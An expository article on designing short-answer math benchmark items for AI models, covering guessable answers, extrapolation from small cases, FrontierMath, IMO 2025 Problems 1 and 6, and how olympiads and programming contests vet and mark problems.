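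Suppose an item in the AIME format describes a triangle ABC with AB = 3 and BC = 50, adds a complicated condition about circles, and asks for AC. Any side of a triangle is shorter than the sum of the other two and longer than their difference, so AC lies between 47 and 53. Because the format requires a whole number, the solver knows the answer is 48, 49, 50, 51 or 52 without using the condition about circles. Sides of 300 and 500 would leave 599 possibilities, though a careful drawing would still narrow them down.

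Even the full 1,000 possible answers are too few to rule out lucky guesses when a model gets thousands of attempts. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) gave four small models 4,096 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems, and the models got between 66 and 78 of them right at least once. Random guessing among the 1,000 answers would be expected to get about 88. The models did worse because they kept repeating the same few answers instead of guessing at random, but one right answer in 4,096 attempts is still almost no evidence of reasoning.

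A longer answer isn't necessarily harder to guess, even though it has far more possible values. Suppose an item asks how many subsets of a set of 201 objects have an even number of members. There are 2^201 subsets in all, so a solver who guesses that half of them qualify will answer 2^200, which is correct and has 61 digits. An answer is protected when it has no short formula that a solver would think of, so requiring at least 20 digits isn't enough.

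Compare the question "How many subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 200 add up to a multiple of 5?" The obvious guess is a fifth of them, or 2^200 / 5, rounded to a whole number. The right answer is

(2^200 + 4 × 2^40) / 5.

The guess matches the correct answer in the first 47 of its 60 digits but gets no credit. The item has a different weakness, because a short program can count the subsets without using the intended argument.

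### FrontierMath's guessproof design

FrontierMath's problems are designed to be "guessproof". According to the benchmark's announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and a solver should have less than a 1 percent chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics. Reviewers checked the problems specifically for this. One sample problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure, which is much harder to guess than a number between 0 and 999.

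The format supports this design, because a Python function can return a matrix or a symbolic expression as easily as a whole number. But it also lets a model guess a long number without working out the digits. Epoch AI lets the submitted function run for up to 30 seconds, so a model that guesses 2^200 can submit just the formula. The instructions also specify the type of answer to return. Reviewers therefore have to catch any problem whose answer has a simple formula. vEnhance, who saw some of the selection process, thought the organizers were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting drafts whose answers a solver might guess by extending a pattern from small cases.

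Reviewers applied the 1 percent figure to drafts as a standard, and nobody measured it by having people or models guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) provides some evidence from 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. The model solved 29 percent of the problems in a single run and 46 percent at least once across all runs. Epoch AI argued that luck played no real part, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

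The 1 percent ceiling alone doesn't justify that conclusion. If GPT-5 had guessed independently in each of 32 runs on the problems it couldn't solve, with a 1 percent chance of success each time, it would have gotten 28 percent of them right at least once. That is enough to explain the whole increase from 29 to 46 percent.

The pattern of the increase is better evidence. With such guesses, going from 16 to 32 runs would have added about 9 percentage points, but it added only 1.5. Epoch AI also drew ten unsolved problems at random and tried each 100 more times without getting a right answer. New lucky guesses were therefore probably much rarer than one in a hundred. The sample is slightly biased, though, because several models had already failed on these problems in earlier runs, which would have removed any that were easy to guess.

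Repeated runs also can't reveal a guess that the model makes every time. If the correct answer is the one anyone would expect, the model will guess it in the first run and in most later ones, and testers will conclude that it solves the problem reliably.

### Right answers without working

Testers can look for such guesses by asking for the answer immediately, with no written working. A right answer to a hard problem would have been suspicious when models could do very little reasoning this way, but the best models can now do a great deal. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a person needs for tasks that GPT-6 Astra gets right half the time without writing out any reasoning. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

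Some immediate right answers come from memory. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tests include some factual recall, although many of the questions require substantial reasoning. An immediate right answer may therefore come from silent reasoning, memory or a guess, and the share of right answers doesn't show how common each source is.

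The list of common answers that Yona and colleagues used avoids this problem because it involves no reasoning or recall. But it shows only how well a solver can guess without reading the question, and reading the question can improve the guesses. There still seems to be no good measurement of the guess rate for current models on expert items, so designers have to estimate it, for example by writing down the answers they would try first if they had no idea how to solve the problem.

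### The costs of answers that are hard to guess

Designers often make an answer harder to guess by adding a calculation to the end of the problem. RIMO suggests replacing "find all triples" with a request for the sum of *a* + *b* + *c* over all of them. The sum is harder to guess than a single small solution, but few mathematicians would want to know it. Epoch AI contrasts the questions in its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, which mathematicians care about for their own sake, with "problems contrived for a test". The extra calculation also gives a solver who understands the mathematics another chance to make a mistake, and this added difficulty is irrelevant unless the item is meant to test careful arithmetic.

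The Leipzig organizers suggested a more natural source of such answers. When mathematicians prove a general result, they often work through examples that are too long to publish. A question about one of these examples can have a complicated answer that somebody actually wanted to know. The organizers also warned in the guidelines that the difficulty shouldn't come solely from a computation.

Requiring a short, checkable answer also changes which parts of a subject a test covers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 400 olympiad problems with short answers, and the geometry problems were mostly about calculating angles and lengths. Olympiad geometry often involves proving that certain points lie on a line or a circle, but such a proof has no numerical answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform, likewise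 left out some competition problems because they required a proof or a construction.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, argues that this kind of selection affects scores. Its author suspects that FrontierMath's scores differed from those in the author's own tests mainly because FrontierMath restricts answers to integers and other concrete expressions. The restriction is even more limiting outside mathematics and physics. For example, a historian's explanation of why an empire collapsed can show great expertise, but it can't be checked against a 60-digit answer key.

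Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a program can confirm that a mathematical object has the required properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. A benchmark that relies on such programs can therefore reward a model for finding a counterexample, but not for showing that there isn't one.

Answers that are hard to guess are also hard for reviewers to check by eye. A reviewer can catch an error in a key of π/4 or 3/2 by comparing it with a rough estimate. In the item about subsets that add up to a multiple of 5, the wrong answer and the right one match until the 48th digit. Complicated keys may have contributed to the errors that Epoch AI corrected in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, although that figure doesn't separate wrong keys from faulty questions.

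## Extrapolating from small cases and computing instead of proving

Making an answer hard to guess does little to stop a solver from computing it or extrapolating it from small cases. A short program can count the 153 ways to cover a 3 × 8 board with dominoes, a number few would guess. A solver who has the counts for a few small boards can often predict the count for a board far too large to search. Mathematicians work this way every day, but it can also earn full marks on an item meant to test a proof.

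### The techniques

The best-known shortcut is *engineer's induction*, working out a few small cases and assuming that the pattern continues. The name plays on mathematical induction, which proves that each case follows from the one before. Suppose the task is to find the largest number of regions you can make in a circle by marking a given number of points on its edge and joining every pair with a straight line. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, so a solver may expect 32 from six points, but the answer is 31.

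A more systematic version is to fit a *recurrence*, a rule that gives each term of a sequence from earlier terms. Dominoes can cover boards of size 3 × 2, 3 × 4, 3 × 6 and 3 × 8 in 3, 11, 41 and 153 ways. The solver assumes that each term is p times the previous term plus q times the one before that:

41 = 11p + 3q

153 = 41p + 11q.

The solution is p = 4 and q = −1. The rule predicts 4 × 153 − 41 = 571 ways for the 3 × 10 board, which a program can confirm. The solver then gets the 29-digit answer for a 3 × 100 board in a fraction of a second, without showing why the rule holds. Fitting a rule with r unknown coefficients takes 2r terms, so only later terms can test it.

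Solvers can also recognize a constant from its decimals. To find the exact area under the curve ln(1 + x) / (1 + x²) between 0 and 1, a solver computes the value numerically, 0.272198261…, and searches simple combinations of familiar constants for a match. The search finds (π ln 2) / 8, which is correct. Such a match is convincing only if it covers more digits than luck could explain. A search through a million formulas with values between 0 and 1 has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching nine digits by accident.

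Another technique is to substitute a convenient special case into a general claim. For example, an item may ask for the sum of the distances from an arbitrary point P inside an equilateral triangle of side length 2 to the three sides. The wording implies that the sum is the same wherever P is, so the solver moves P to a corner, where two of the distances are zero and the third is the triangle's height, √3.

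Numerical optimization searches for a maximum instead of proving what it is. In the problem about the largest value of a²b + b²c + c²a, guessing that the variables are equal gives the wrong answer, but a program that climbs from many random starting points will report the right one, 4.0000, almost at once. Such a program can still miss a maximum on a narrow peak.

Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME asks for the number of ordered triples of positive whole numbers up to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. A program can solve it by exhaustive search, checking each of the roughly 387 million triples. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* calls the problem easy with a Python script and much harder without one. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, got it right in 2 of 100 attempts.

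A solver may also assume an unproved statement because the calculation needs it. For example, a solver may start with x = 0, repeatedly replace x by √(2 + x), and assume that the values approach a limit L. Then L = √(2 + L), so L = 2, which is correct. The same reasoning gives L = 1 for the rule "replace x by 2 − x", but those values alternate between 0 and 2.

### A problem that one small case answers

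Small cases behave differently in two problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 1 uses the points (a, b) where a and b are positive integers and a + b ≤ n + 1. These points form a triangle with n points along each side. A line is *sunny* if it isn't parallel to any side of that triangle. For each n ≥ 3, the solver must find every k for which n different lines, exactly k of them sunny, can cover all the points.

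For n = 3 there are six points and three lines. The lines x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3 cover all the points, and none of them is sunny. Replacing x = 3 by y = x − 2, which also passes through (3, 1), gives one sunny line. Three sunny lines also work:

- one through (1, 1) and (2, 2)
- one through (1, 2) and (3, 1)
- one through (1, 3) and (2, 1).

Exactly two sunny lines are impossible. If one line runs along a side of the triangle, it covers three points, and the other three form a smaller triangle. The remaining two lines must cover those three points, so one of them passes through two points and is parallel to a side. That leaves at most one sunny line. If no line runs along a side, each line covers at most two points, so each must cover exactly two to reach all six. A corner can't share its line with another corner or with the middle of an adjacent side, since that line would run along a side.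 Each corner must therefore share a line with the middle of the opposite side, which makes all three lines sunny.

So the answer is 0, 1 or 3 for n = 3 and for every larger n. Chen (2025) proves this in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* by counting the 3(n − 1) points on the edge of the triangle. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. If none of the n lines ran along a side, they would cover at most 2n edge points, which is fewer than 3(n − 1) when n ≥ 4. One line must therefore run along a side. Removing it leaves a triangle with n − 1 points per side, covered by n − 1 lines, with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this leads back to n = 3. Conversely, adding lines along a side extends each arrangement for n = 3 to any larger n.

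A solver who works out only n = 3 gets the complete answer without knowing any of this. Olympiad contestants must also write the proof, but a short-answer version of the item would test almost nothing beyond the six-point case.

Requiring a larger number as the answer wouldn't fix the item. Suppose it asks how many different sets of 2025 lines, exactly three of them sunny, cover the triangle for n = 2025. Chen's argument shows that each such set is determined by how many lines lie along each of the three sides before only six points remain, so the count is (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, or 2,047,276. That number is hard to guess, but the counts for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6 are 1, 3, 6 and 10, a pattern that is easy to continue.

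### A problem where small cases mislead

In Problem 6, the solver places non-overlapping rectangular tiles on an n × n grid, with n = 2025, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The goal is to find the smallest number of tiles needed.

The obvious plan is to leave the diagonal uncovered. Each of the n − 1 squares just above the diagonal then needs its own tile, because any rectangle containing two of them also contains a diagonal square. The same is true of the n − 1 squares just below it, and no tile can contain a square from each group. One strip per row on each side of the diagonal covers everything else, so this plan takes exactly 2n − 2 tiles.

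No other plan does better for n up to 3. For n = 4 the formula gives 6, but five tiles are enough. Each letter here is a tile, and the dots are uncovered squares:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

For n = 2025 the diagonal plan takes 4,048 tiles, and the true minimum is 2,112.

In *Vibe Reasoning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the problem to GPT-5, which confidently answered 4,048, the value given by 2n − 2. When they told it to check small cases with code, it computed the exact minimum for n = 2 to 8 and found that its formula was wrong. It then proposed another tempting formula, (3n − 1)/2 rounded down, which fits all seven values but fails at n = 9.

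| n | True minimum | 2n − 2 | (3n − 1)/2, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| 9 | 12 | 16 | 13 |
| 2025 | 2,112 | 4,048 | 3,037 |

The researchers then suggested looking at perfect squares, since 2025 is 45². GPT-5 found a repeating block structure in the best arrangements for grids with side lengths 4, 9, 16 and 25. It conjectured that a k² × k² grid needs k² + 2k − 3 tiles, which gives 2,112 for k = 45. This was also engineer's induction, and the answer was correct. A short-answer version of Problem 6 would therefore stop only solvers who extrapolate from the wrong cases.

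Chen gives the minimum for any n as n + 2√n − 3, rounded up, which agrees with all seven of GPT-5's exact values. When n is a perfect square m², the pattern in the 4 × 4 grid extends to (m − 1)² square tiles of side m, plus 4(m − 1) tiles around the edges. For m = 45, the total is 1,936 + 176 = 2,112.

Proving that fewer tiles can't work is harder. The columns of the uncovered squares, listed row by row, are the numbers from 1 to n in some order. Let r and f be the lengths of the longest rising and longest falling subsequences of this list. Each number has a pair of lengths, those of the longest rising and longest falling subsequences that end at it. No two numbers have the same pair, because the later number extends either the rising or the falling subsequence that ends at the earlier one. There are only r × f possible pairs, so rf is at least n, which is the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. It follows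 that r + f is at least 2√n. The difficult last step uses the two subsequences to choose n + r + f − 3 covered squares, no two of which can share a tile.

The bound gives sensible results in both arrangements above. On the diagonal, r = n and f = 1, so the bound is 2n − 2 tiles. In the 4 × 4 grid, r and f are both 2, so the bound is five. In February 2026, lean-tom (2026), a contributor to the Lean community's forum, announced a complete machine-checked solution of about 4,700 lines.

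Models have also produced false proofs for this problem, using two of the techniques described earlier. One proof, in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), treats a special case as general. It claims that you can always reorder the columns, moving the tiles with them, so that the uncovered squares lie on the diagonal. But moving a column out of the middle of a tile cuts the tile in two. Another, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), makes the counting easy by assuming that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows. But tile C in the 4 × 4 grid is to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third.

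### What separates the two problems

In Problem 1, every arrangement for n ≥ 4 is an arrangement for n − 1 with one line added along a side, so the smallest case, n = 3, gives the answer for every n. In Problem 6, the best arrangement for n = 2025 is built from tiles 45 squares wide, and the advantage of such large tiles is barely visible in a small grid.

This also explains why the wrong formulas fit so well. Each time n increases by one, the minimum rises by about 1 + 1/√n on average, which is 1.5 near n = 4, about 1.33 near n = 9, and only 1.02 near n = 2025. A solver who fits a straight line to small cases therefore gets too steep a slope. The line 2n − 2 is tangent to the curve n + 2√n − 3 at n = 1, and the line 3n/2 − 1 is tangent to it at n = 4. Rounding 3n/2 − 1 up gives GPT-5's other wrong formula.

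The line 4n/3, which is tangent to the curve at n = 9, is even more misleading. It gives the exact minimum for every multiple of 3 from 3 to 21 and first fails at 24, where it gives 32 instead of 31. A solver could check those seven cases, see that they all match, and confidently give the wrong answer of 2,700.

A designer can therefore judge whether an item allows engineer's induction by asking whether larger cases permit anything that smaller ones don't. Even when they do, the choice of n can reveal the pattern. Changing n from 2025 to 2026 makes the minimum 2,114, which the simple formula for perfect squares doesn't give directly. But Chen notes that the solution is more complicated when n isn't a perfect square, so the change would also make the item harder for solvers who reason as intended.

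### What testers saw in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's announcement in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved 25 percent of FrontierMath's problems started an argument about whether models were reaching the answers in these ways. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, as saying afterwards that about 40 percent of the problems models had solved so far were in Tier 1, 50 percent in Tier 2 and 10 percent in Tier 3, the hardest tier at the time. Most of the Tier 3 solutions and many of the Tier 2 ones came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding".

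Glazer didn't specify the shortcuts, and "many" could mean a tenth of the solved problems or half of them.

About six weeks after the o3 announcement, OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, had solved 32 percent of FrontierMath using Python, including 28 percent of Tier 3. The forum post that criticized FrontierMath's restriction to concrete answers was about this model. The poster, a former olympiad medalist, had given o3-mini Hungarian school-contest problems that required proofs and found it weaker than the medalist had been in ninth grade. Glazer replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could. In its long reasoning records, the model often caught its own errors and backtracked until it reached an approach it was confident in.

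The reply explains why the public version, which scored only 11 percent in Epoch AI's own test, seemed so much weaker. The reply doesn't show whether the methods o3-mini relied on were proofs, because a model can check its calculations carefully and still extrapolate from them.

Epoch AI reviewed two models from 2025 and found that one of them, Grok 4, usually relied on long calculations rather than insight. One contest problem is to find the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The official solution solves the same problem for triangles, then rectangles, then the hexagon. Grok 4 used coordinates and an integral over four variables. This is a valid solution, and it would be a shortcut only if the item was meant to test geometric insight.

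In a 2024 olympiad problem, a snail must cross a board with 2,023 columns and 2,022 hidden monsters, no two of them in the same row or column. The snail goes back to the start whenever it meets a monster, and the solver must say how many attempts guarantee success. The answer is 3. Grok 4 gave it several times out of ten, but with a strategy that fails if the monsters in two neighboring columns are diagonally adjacent. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that Google's model did the same four times out of ten. The problem was already public, so the models may have remembered the answer. The answer is also 3 for much smaller boards, so a solver could find it by writing a program that plays the game on one of those.

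Deep Think also used engineer's induction on a variant of one of FrontierMath's public sample problems, about a procedure for sorting lists. Solving the problem requires a formula from a 2020 paper. Sometimes the model recalled the formula, though it cited the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and extrapolating. Epoch AI says that the real FrontierMath problems are harder than this one and designed to resist the strategy.

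Some evidence suggests that models could get around the creative steps the problems' writers intended. The writers had rated each problem for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it required. Deep Think did worse on problems with high ratings for background (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24), but creativity made little difference (−0.09). Epoch AI's explanation is that a solver who knows more of the literature has less to invent. Recalling a relevant theorem is often legitimate, so the weak correlation doesn't measure shortcuts. Writers may also have used the creativity scale differently.

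Naskręcki wrote a Tier 4 problem and analyzed one model's eleven attempts at it in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*. The answer is a large whole number, and the official solution has seven steps. The model began every attempt by experimenting with small cases. In three attempts, it extrapolated its final answer from those cases, and the results were too high by 6.4, 6.5 and 6.8 percent. In two more, it answered zero. In the other six, it submitted a program. One of these programs gave the right answer, and in that attempt the model had found all seven steps.

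In this case the item worked as intended. It rejected three decent estimates that a 10 percent scoring margin would have accepted, and the only attempt that earned credit had done the reasoning. But this is one problem, and its writer probably took more care over it than most.

### Stronger systems in 2026

Systems built on newer models still start from small cases, but they are better at abandoning false patterns. When the olympiad took place in July 2025, no language model found the right answer to Problem 6, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). That December, GPT-5 needed human hints to reach the answer, 2,112, and the researchers switched to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for the proof.

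The evidence for that proof was weak. In the condensed transcript, the model tests its method for choosing squares on 100 random arrangements of a 10 × 10 grid, reports that it worked for 98 percent of them, and declares the bound established. A proof must cover every arrangement, so the two failures needed an explanation.

*STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the same team that solved the problem without hints. The system uses GPT-5.5 in three roles. One proposes arguments, one checks them, and one keeps track of what has failed and decides when to change plans. The system first tried to prove that at least 2,700 tiles were necessary, the number given by the formula 4n/3. Then its own calculations produced an arrangement with 2,112. It dropped the plan, ruled out trying to prove any higher bound, and proved that no arrangement could use fewer. The run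 took 8 hours and 18 minutes.

A problem from MathArena's Apex 2025 collection of hard contest questions misled the system in a similar way. For a polygon drawn along the lines of a square grid, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the numbers of grid squares, inside or outside, that have exactly one, two or three sides on its boundary. The task is to find the largest k for which a₁ + a₂ > k·a₃ always holds. A family of comb-shaped polygons gives values of (a₁ + a₂)/a₃ that approach 3/4 from above, and the system's search of shapes with up to 10 squares found no ratio below 3/4. The right answer is 1/2. The system eventually showed this with a family of polygons whose ratio first falls below 3/4 when the polygon contains 49 copies of a 4 × 4 pattern.

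GPT-5.5 on its own found the right answer in one of eight attempts. The system also began with 3/4 and failed three times to prove it. It then concluded that the statement was false, looked for larger patterns and found a proof for 1/2.

Wu and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered, using the cheaper GPT-5.2. Removing the initial phase, in which the system tries small cases and drafts conjectures, lowered its score on Apex 2025 only from 52 to 50 percent. Removing its ability to go back and change plans cut the score to 17 percent. This suggests that a system gains more from being able to give up a wrong conjecture than from an extra round of looking for conjectures. It doesn't show that small cases are useless, because the system could still use them in later phases.

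The type of answer also seems to affect how much a system computes. Results that came directly from running code made up 43 percent of the system's tagged claims on the 2025 AIME, which asks for numerical answers, but only 14 to 17 percent on three contests that ask for proofs. Part of the difference must come from the problems themselves, since AIME problems involve more calculation.

GPT-5.5 needs the supervision to solve Problem 6, at least for now. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, four attempts at each of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, and none of them solved Problem 6. The results are from June and don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

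### When an item should welcome experiment

Mathematicians have always found theorems through this kind of computing, even though it can look like cheating. As a teenager, Gauss studied tables of primes and guessed how quickly they thin out, about a century before anyone proved it. The STAR-PólyaMath system is named after George Pólya, who advised students in *How to Solve It* to start with easier related problems. A test that gave no credit for such work would fail to measure a large part of what makes a mathematician productive.

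Gauss's estimate also shows that computed cases can mislead. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate is sometimes lower than the true number of primes, even though it is slightly higher in every case that anyone has computed. Experiment is a skill partly because someone has to judge when the evidence is good enough.

If an item is meant to measure how well solvers find true statements, the writer should therefore let them experiment and choose a problem on which careful experimenters do better than careless ones. Problem 6 would be a good choice as a short-answer item. Careless extrapolation gives 4,048, 3,037 or 2,700, and a solver gets the correct answer, 2,112, only by distrusting a formula that fits seven cases. Problem 1 would be a poor choice, because a solver who checks one case does as well as one who checks a hundred.

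It would also be useful to know whether the solver realizes its answer is a conjecture, but asking how confident it is may not reveal this. In Naskręcki's eleven attempts, the model expressed serious doubt every time and called its one correct answer "our best guess".

Designers can ask for an explicit construction as well as a numerical answer. For half of the ComBench problems, the model must submit an arrangement, which a program checks separately from the proof. The reference construction for Problem 6 uses a 25 × 25 grid, where the minimum is 32 tiles. A solver may find such an arrangement by any kind of search, but can't pass the check just by extrapolating the number 32. The arrangement shows that 32 tiles are enough but not that 31 are too few, so an item meant to test that part of the argument has to ask for a proof.

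Writers should also decide whether solvers may run code, because that can change what the item measures. The AIME problem about cubes tests number theory when solvers work by hand, but basic programming when they can run code. Epoch AI argues in its review that AIME scores achieved with Python should be disregarded for this reason. Banning code would be just as misleading for an item about research skills, since researchers use computers. The writer can allow code and choose a problem that remains hard with it, as Naskręcki did.

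## How olympiads and programming contests vet problems

Problem setters for mathematical olympiads and programming contests have decades of practice at keeping students from scoring without the intended reasoning. Olympiads do this mainly by having experts mark written proofs. Programming contests automatically test each program on inputs the contestant hasn't seen. A short-answer item for an AI model has neither protection, so designers who borrow from these contests need to know which parts of the vetting still work without them.

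### A problem's path through the IMO

Each country in the IMO except the host may propose up to six problems, with solutions. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), only the team leader may submit them. The problems must be new and must not have been used in or suggested for any other competition. More than 110 countries take part, so the limit would allow over 600 proposals a year.

The host of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) appoints a Problem Selection Committee, which cuts the proposals down to a shortlist. In about 2002, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the equivalent contest in programming, compared the IMO's selection process with its own and put the IMO's shortlist at about 30 problems, which fitted on four pages.

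The team leaders form the Jury, which picks the final six problems from the shortlist by majority vote. For the 2026 contest in Shanghai, the leaders received the shortlist on July 10, three days before their students arrived and five days before the first exam. Except in an emergency, they may not communicate with the students until the second exam is over. A leader who recognizes a shortlisted problem, or whose team or trainers have met it before, must inform the Jury, which can then choose another. The rest of the shortlist stays secret until the following year's IMO has finished.

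Experts can misjudge a problem's difficulty even after this much vetting. Evan Chen, who sets and marks olympiad problems, helped mark Problem 3 at the 2025 IMO. Problems in that position are meant to be among the hardest, and Chen usually feels lucky to solve one within the four and a half hours that contestants get. Chen (2025) recalls in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that this one took about an hour before breakfast, and that it was then obvious the Jury had overestimated its difficulty.

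### What a bare answer earns

Each IMO solution is worth up to seven points, and according to the IMO, full marks require a complete and correct argument. The markers, known as coordinators, first solve each problem themselves and discuss what other solutions might look like. They then write a marking scheme, which the Jury approves before they use it.

In 2024 Chen marked the problem about a snail crossing a board of hidden monsters. Grok 4 later gave the right number for this problem, but its strategy doesn't always work. The coordinators proved that every optimal strategy follows a single pattern, so they knew in advance what a correct solution had to contain. The marking scheme listed many kinds of partial progress, but only two mattered for almost all scripts, each worth one point. Most students got 0, 1 or 7 points. A student who submitted Grok 4's strategy could not have gotten full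 marks, even with the right number.

The IMO treats its marking schemes as internal, but other contests publish theirs. Georg Mohr, a Danish competition, hosts the scheme for the 2022 Nordic Mathematical Contest. Problem 3 is about a two-player number game, and the answer depends on whether a number n is prime. The scheme gives one of the seven points for the correct answer alone, four for the case where n is prime, and two for the case where it isn't. Within each case, half the points are for a correct strategy and half for a proof that it works.

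The scheme also includes a tempting wrong strategy, in which the second player always answers the number x with 2x. This earns none of the four points for prime n, because the first player can start with 2 and then take 1, and the second player can no longer reply with 2. A solver who guessed the answer and made up a plausible strategy would therefore score 1 out of 7, but would get full marks on a short-answer item.

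British markers follow a similar principle. UKMT's *BMO1 2026 report*, on the first round of the British Mathematical Olympiad, explains that markers first decide whether a script has a workable overall strategy. If it does, they start near 10 points and subtract for errors. If it doesn't, they start at 0 and add at most 4 for special cases or insights. On many problems a score of 5 is impossible.

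A marking scheme can also reward a guess generously when guessing is the hard part. One problem in the IMC, a competition for university students, asks for an unknown function. IMC's *Marking schemes day 2* gives four points for guessing the correct function and only one for verifying that it works, which is routine once the insight needed to find the function is there. Guessing was easier in the Nordic game, where a guesser could just say "prime".

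Human marking can also give credit to students who reason well and then slip, while a short-answer item would give them nothing. Chen wishes that the 2025 scheme had covered students whose final number was too low because of a small, fixable mistake. Human marking takes time, however. Chen read scripts for the snail problem from three in the afternoon until one in the morning, and then had to defend the scores in meetings with the team leaders.

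### Inside a smaller contest

Chen also runs the United States Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), a contest with six proof problems. In its guidelines for authors, updated in October (USEMO, 2025), USEMO asks for a full solution and an estimate of the difficulty. Authors must also name everyone else who has seen the problem, including friends they have mentioned it to, and any contest they have sent it to before. According to the guidelines, marking is a bottleneck, so a problem with a short solution that is easy to grade has a better chance of being selected. The need for easy grading also pushes benchmarks toward short answers.

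Chen (2020), in *USEMO Problem Development, Behind the Scenes*, describes how the organizers put 20 to 30 draft problems into a packet and give 10 to 25 volunteers several weeks to work on them. They randomize the order because a problem's position had influenced reviewers' opinions of its difficulty. They also hold back the solutions until about halfway through so that reviewers try the problems first.

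Reviewers rate each draft's difficulty by the IMO position it would suit, and its quality on a five-step scale. To average the quality ratings, Chen gives each step a weight:

| Rating | Weight |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable | −0.75 |
| Mediocre | −0.5 |
| Acceptable | 0 |
| Nice | 1 |
| Excellent | 1.5 |

A draft that five reviewers all rate Acceptable averages 0. A draft with three ratings of Nice and two of Unsuitable averages (3 × 1 − 2 × 0.75) / 5 = 0.3, so the divisive problem scores higher. Chen pays more attention to the written comments than to the averages. In the comments, reviewers describe other solutions and explain which six problems they would choose.

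Neither scale covers whether a solver could guess the answer. Reviewers can mention this in a comment, but they have little reason to, since a guess would get almost no points. A designer who reuses this form for short-answer items would have to add a question about guessing.

Once the organizers have a draft exam, it goes through *testsolving*, in which 5 to 10 people who haven't seen the packet attempt it under roughly exam conditions. Chen uses this mostly as a sanity check, for example to make sure the exam isn't far too hard, and advises against drastic changes so late. The organizers then send the final problems and solutions to all the reviewers and testsolvers, who look for remaining errors and ambiguities.

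Someone testing a problem can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. In Problem 1 of the 2025 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, the positive integers below N that share no factor greater than 1 with N are listed in increasing order. The solver must find every N ≥ 3 for which the sum of any two neighbors in the list does share such a factor with N. For N = 9, the list is 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, and the sums are 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. All are multiples of 3, so 9 works. The full answer is every even number from 4 up and every power of 3.

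In *EGMO 2025 ??% Speedrun*, Glen (2025) describes trying this problem in free time at the event, having testsolved a different one for the contest. Glen admits to "wrong reasoning leading to the right answer". If a testsolver reports only the answer, organizers will count such an attempt as a normal success, so they need to see the working. A solver could also find the pattern by checking every N up to 30, which would be harmless at the olympiad but would ruin a short-answer version.

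### Marking by hidden tests

Contestants in a programming contest write a program that must give the correct output for any allowed input within a time limit. Nobody reads their reasoning. A contest coordinator who writes as "nor" explains that the tests have to take the place of a proof, because contestants don't have to show that their method always works.

Suppose the task is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible, given the coin values. A tempting method is to keep taking the largest coin that fits. This always works with coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25, but with coins of 1, 3 and 4 it gives 4 + 1 + 1 for 6, although 3 + 3 uses fewer coins. A program that uses this method will pass if the hidden tests include only ordinary currencies, and contestants call such tests *weak*.

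Setters can't run every possible input, so nor recommends combining three kinds: all possible inputs up to a small size, some random inputs of the largest size, and inputs designed to break every wrong method the setters can think of. The coin problem shows why the small inputs should be exhaustive. Eight sets of coins include 1 and have no value above 4. Trying each set with every amount from 1 to 6 makes 48 tests, and only one, paying 6 with coins of 1, 3 and 4, exposes the wrong method. Ten tests picked at random from the 48 would miss it 79 percent of the time.

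Preparing such tests takes so long that the IOI can't choose its tasks a few days before the exam, as the IMO does. A committee chooses them well in advance, and the team leaders can then object. If a task has already appeared in another competition, the IOI treats that as a major objection and may withdraw the task.

Problem authors can help by supplying wrong solutions along with the right one. *Problemsetting for the USACO* (bqi343), a guide by a setter for the main US programming olympiad, asks authors to include code for slow or incorrect methods if possible, so that organizers can check that the tests reject it. The guide also lists failing to prove the official solution correct as a common mistake. If that solution is wrong, the tests will reward contestants who make the same error as the author.

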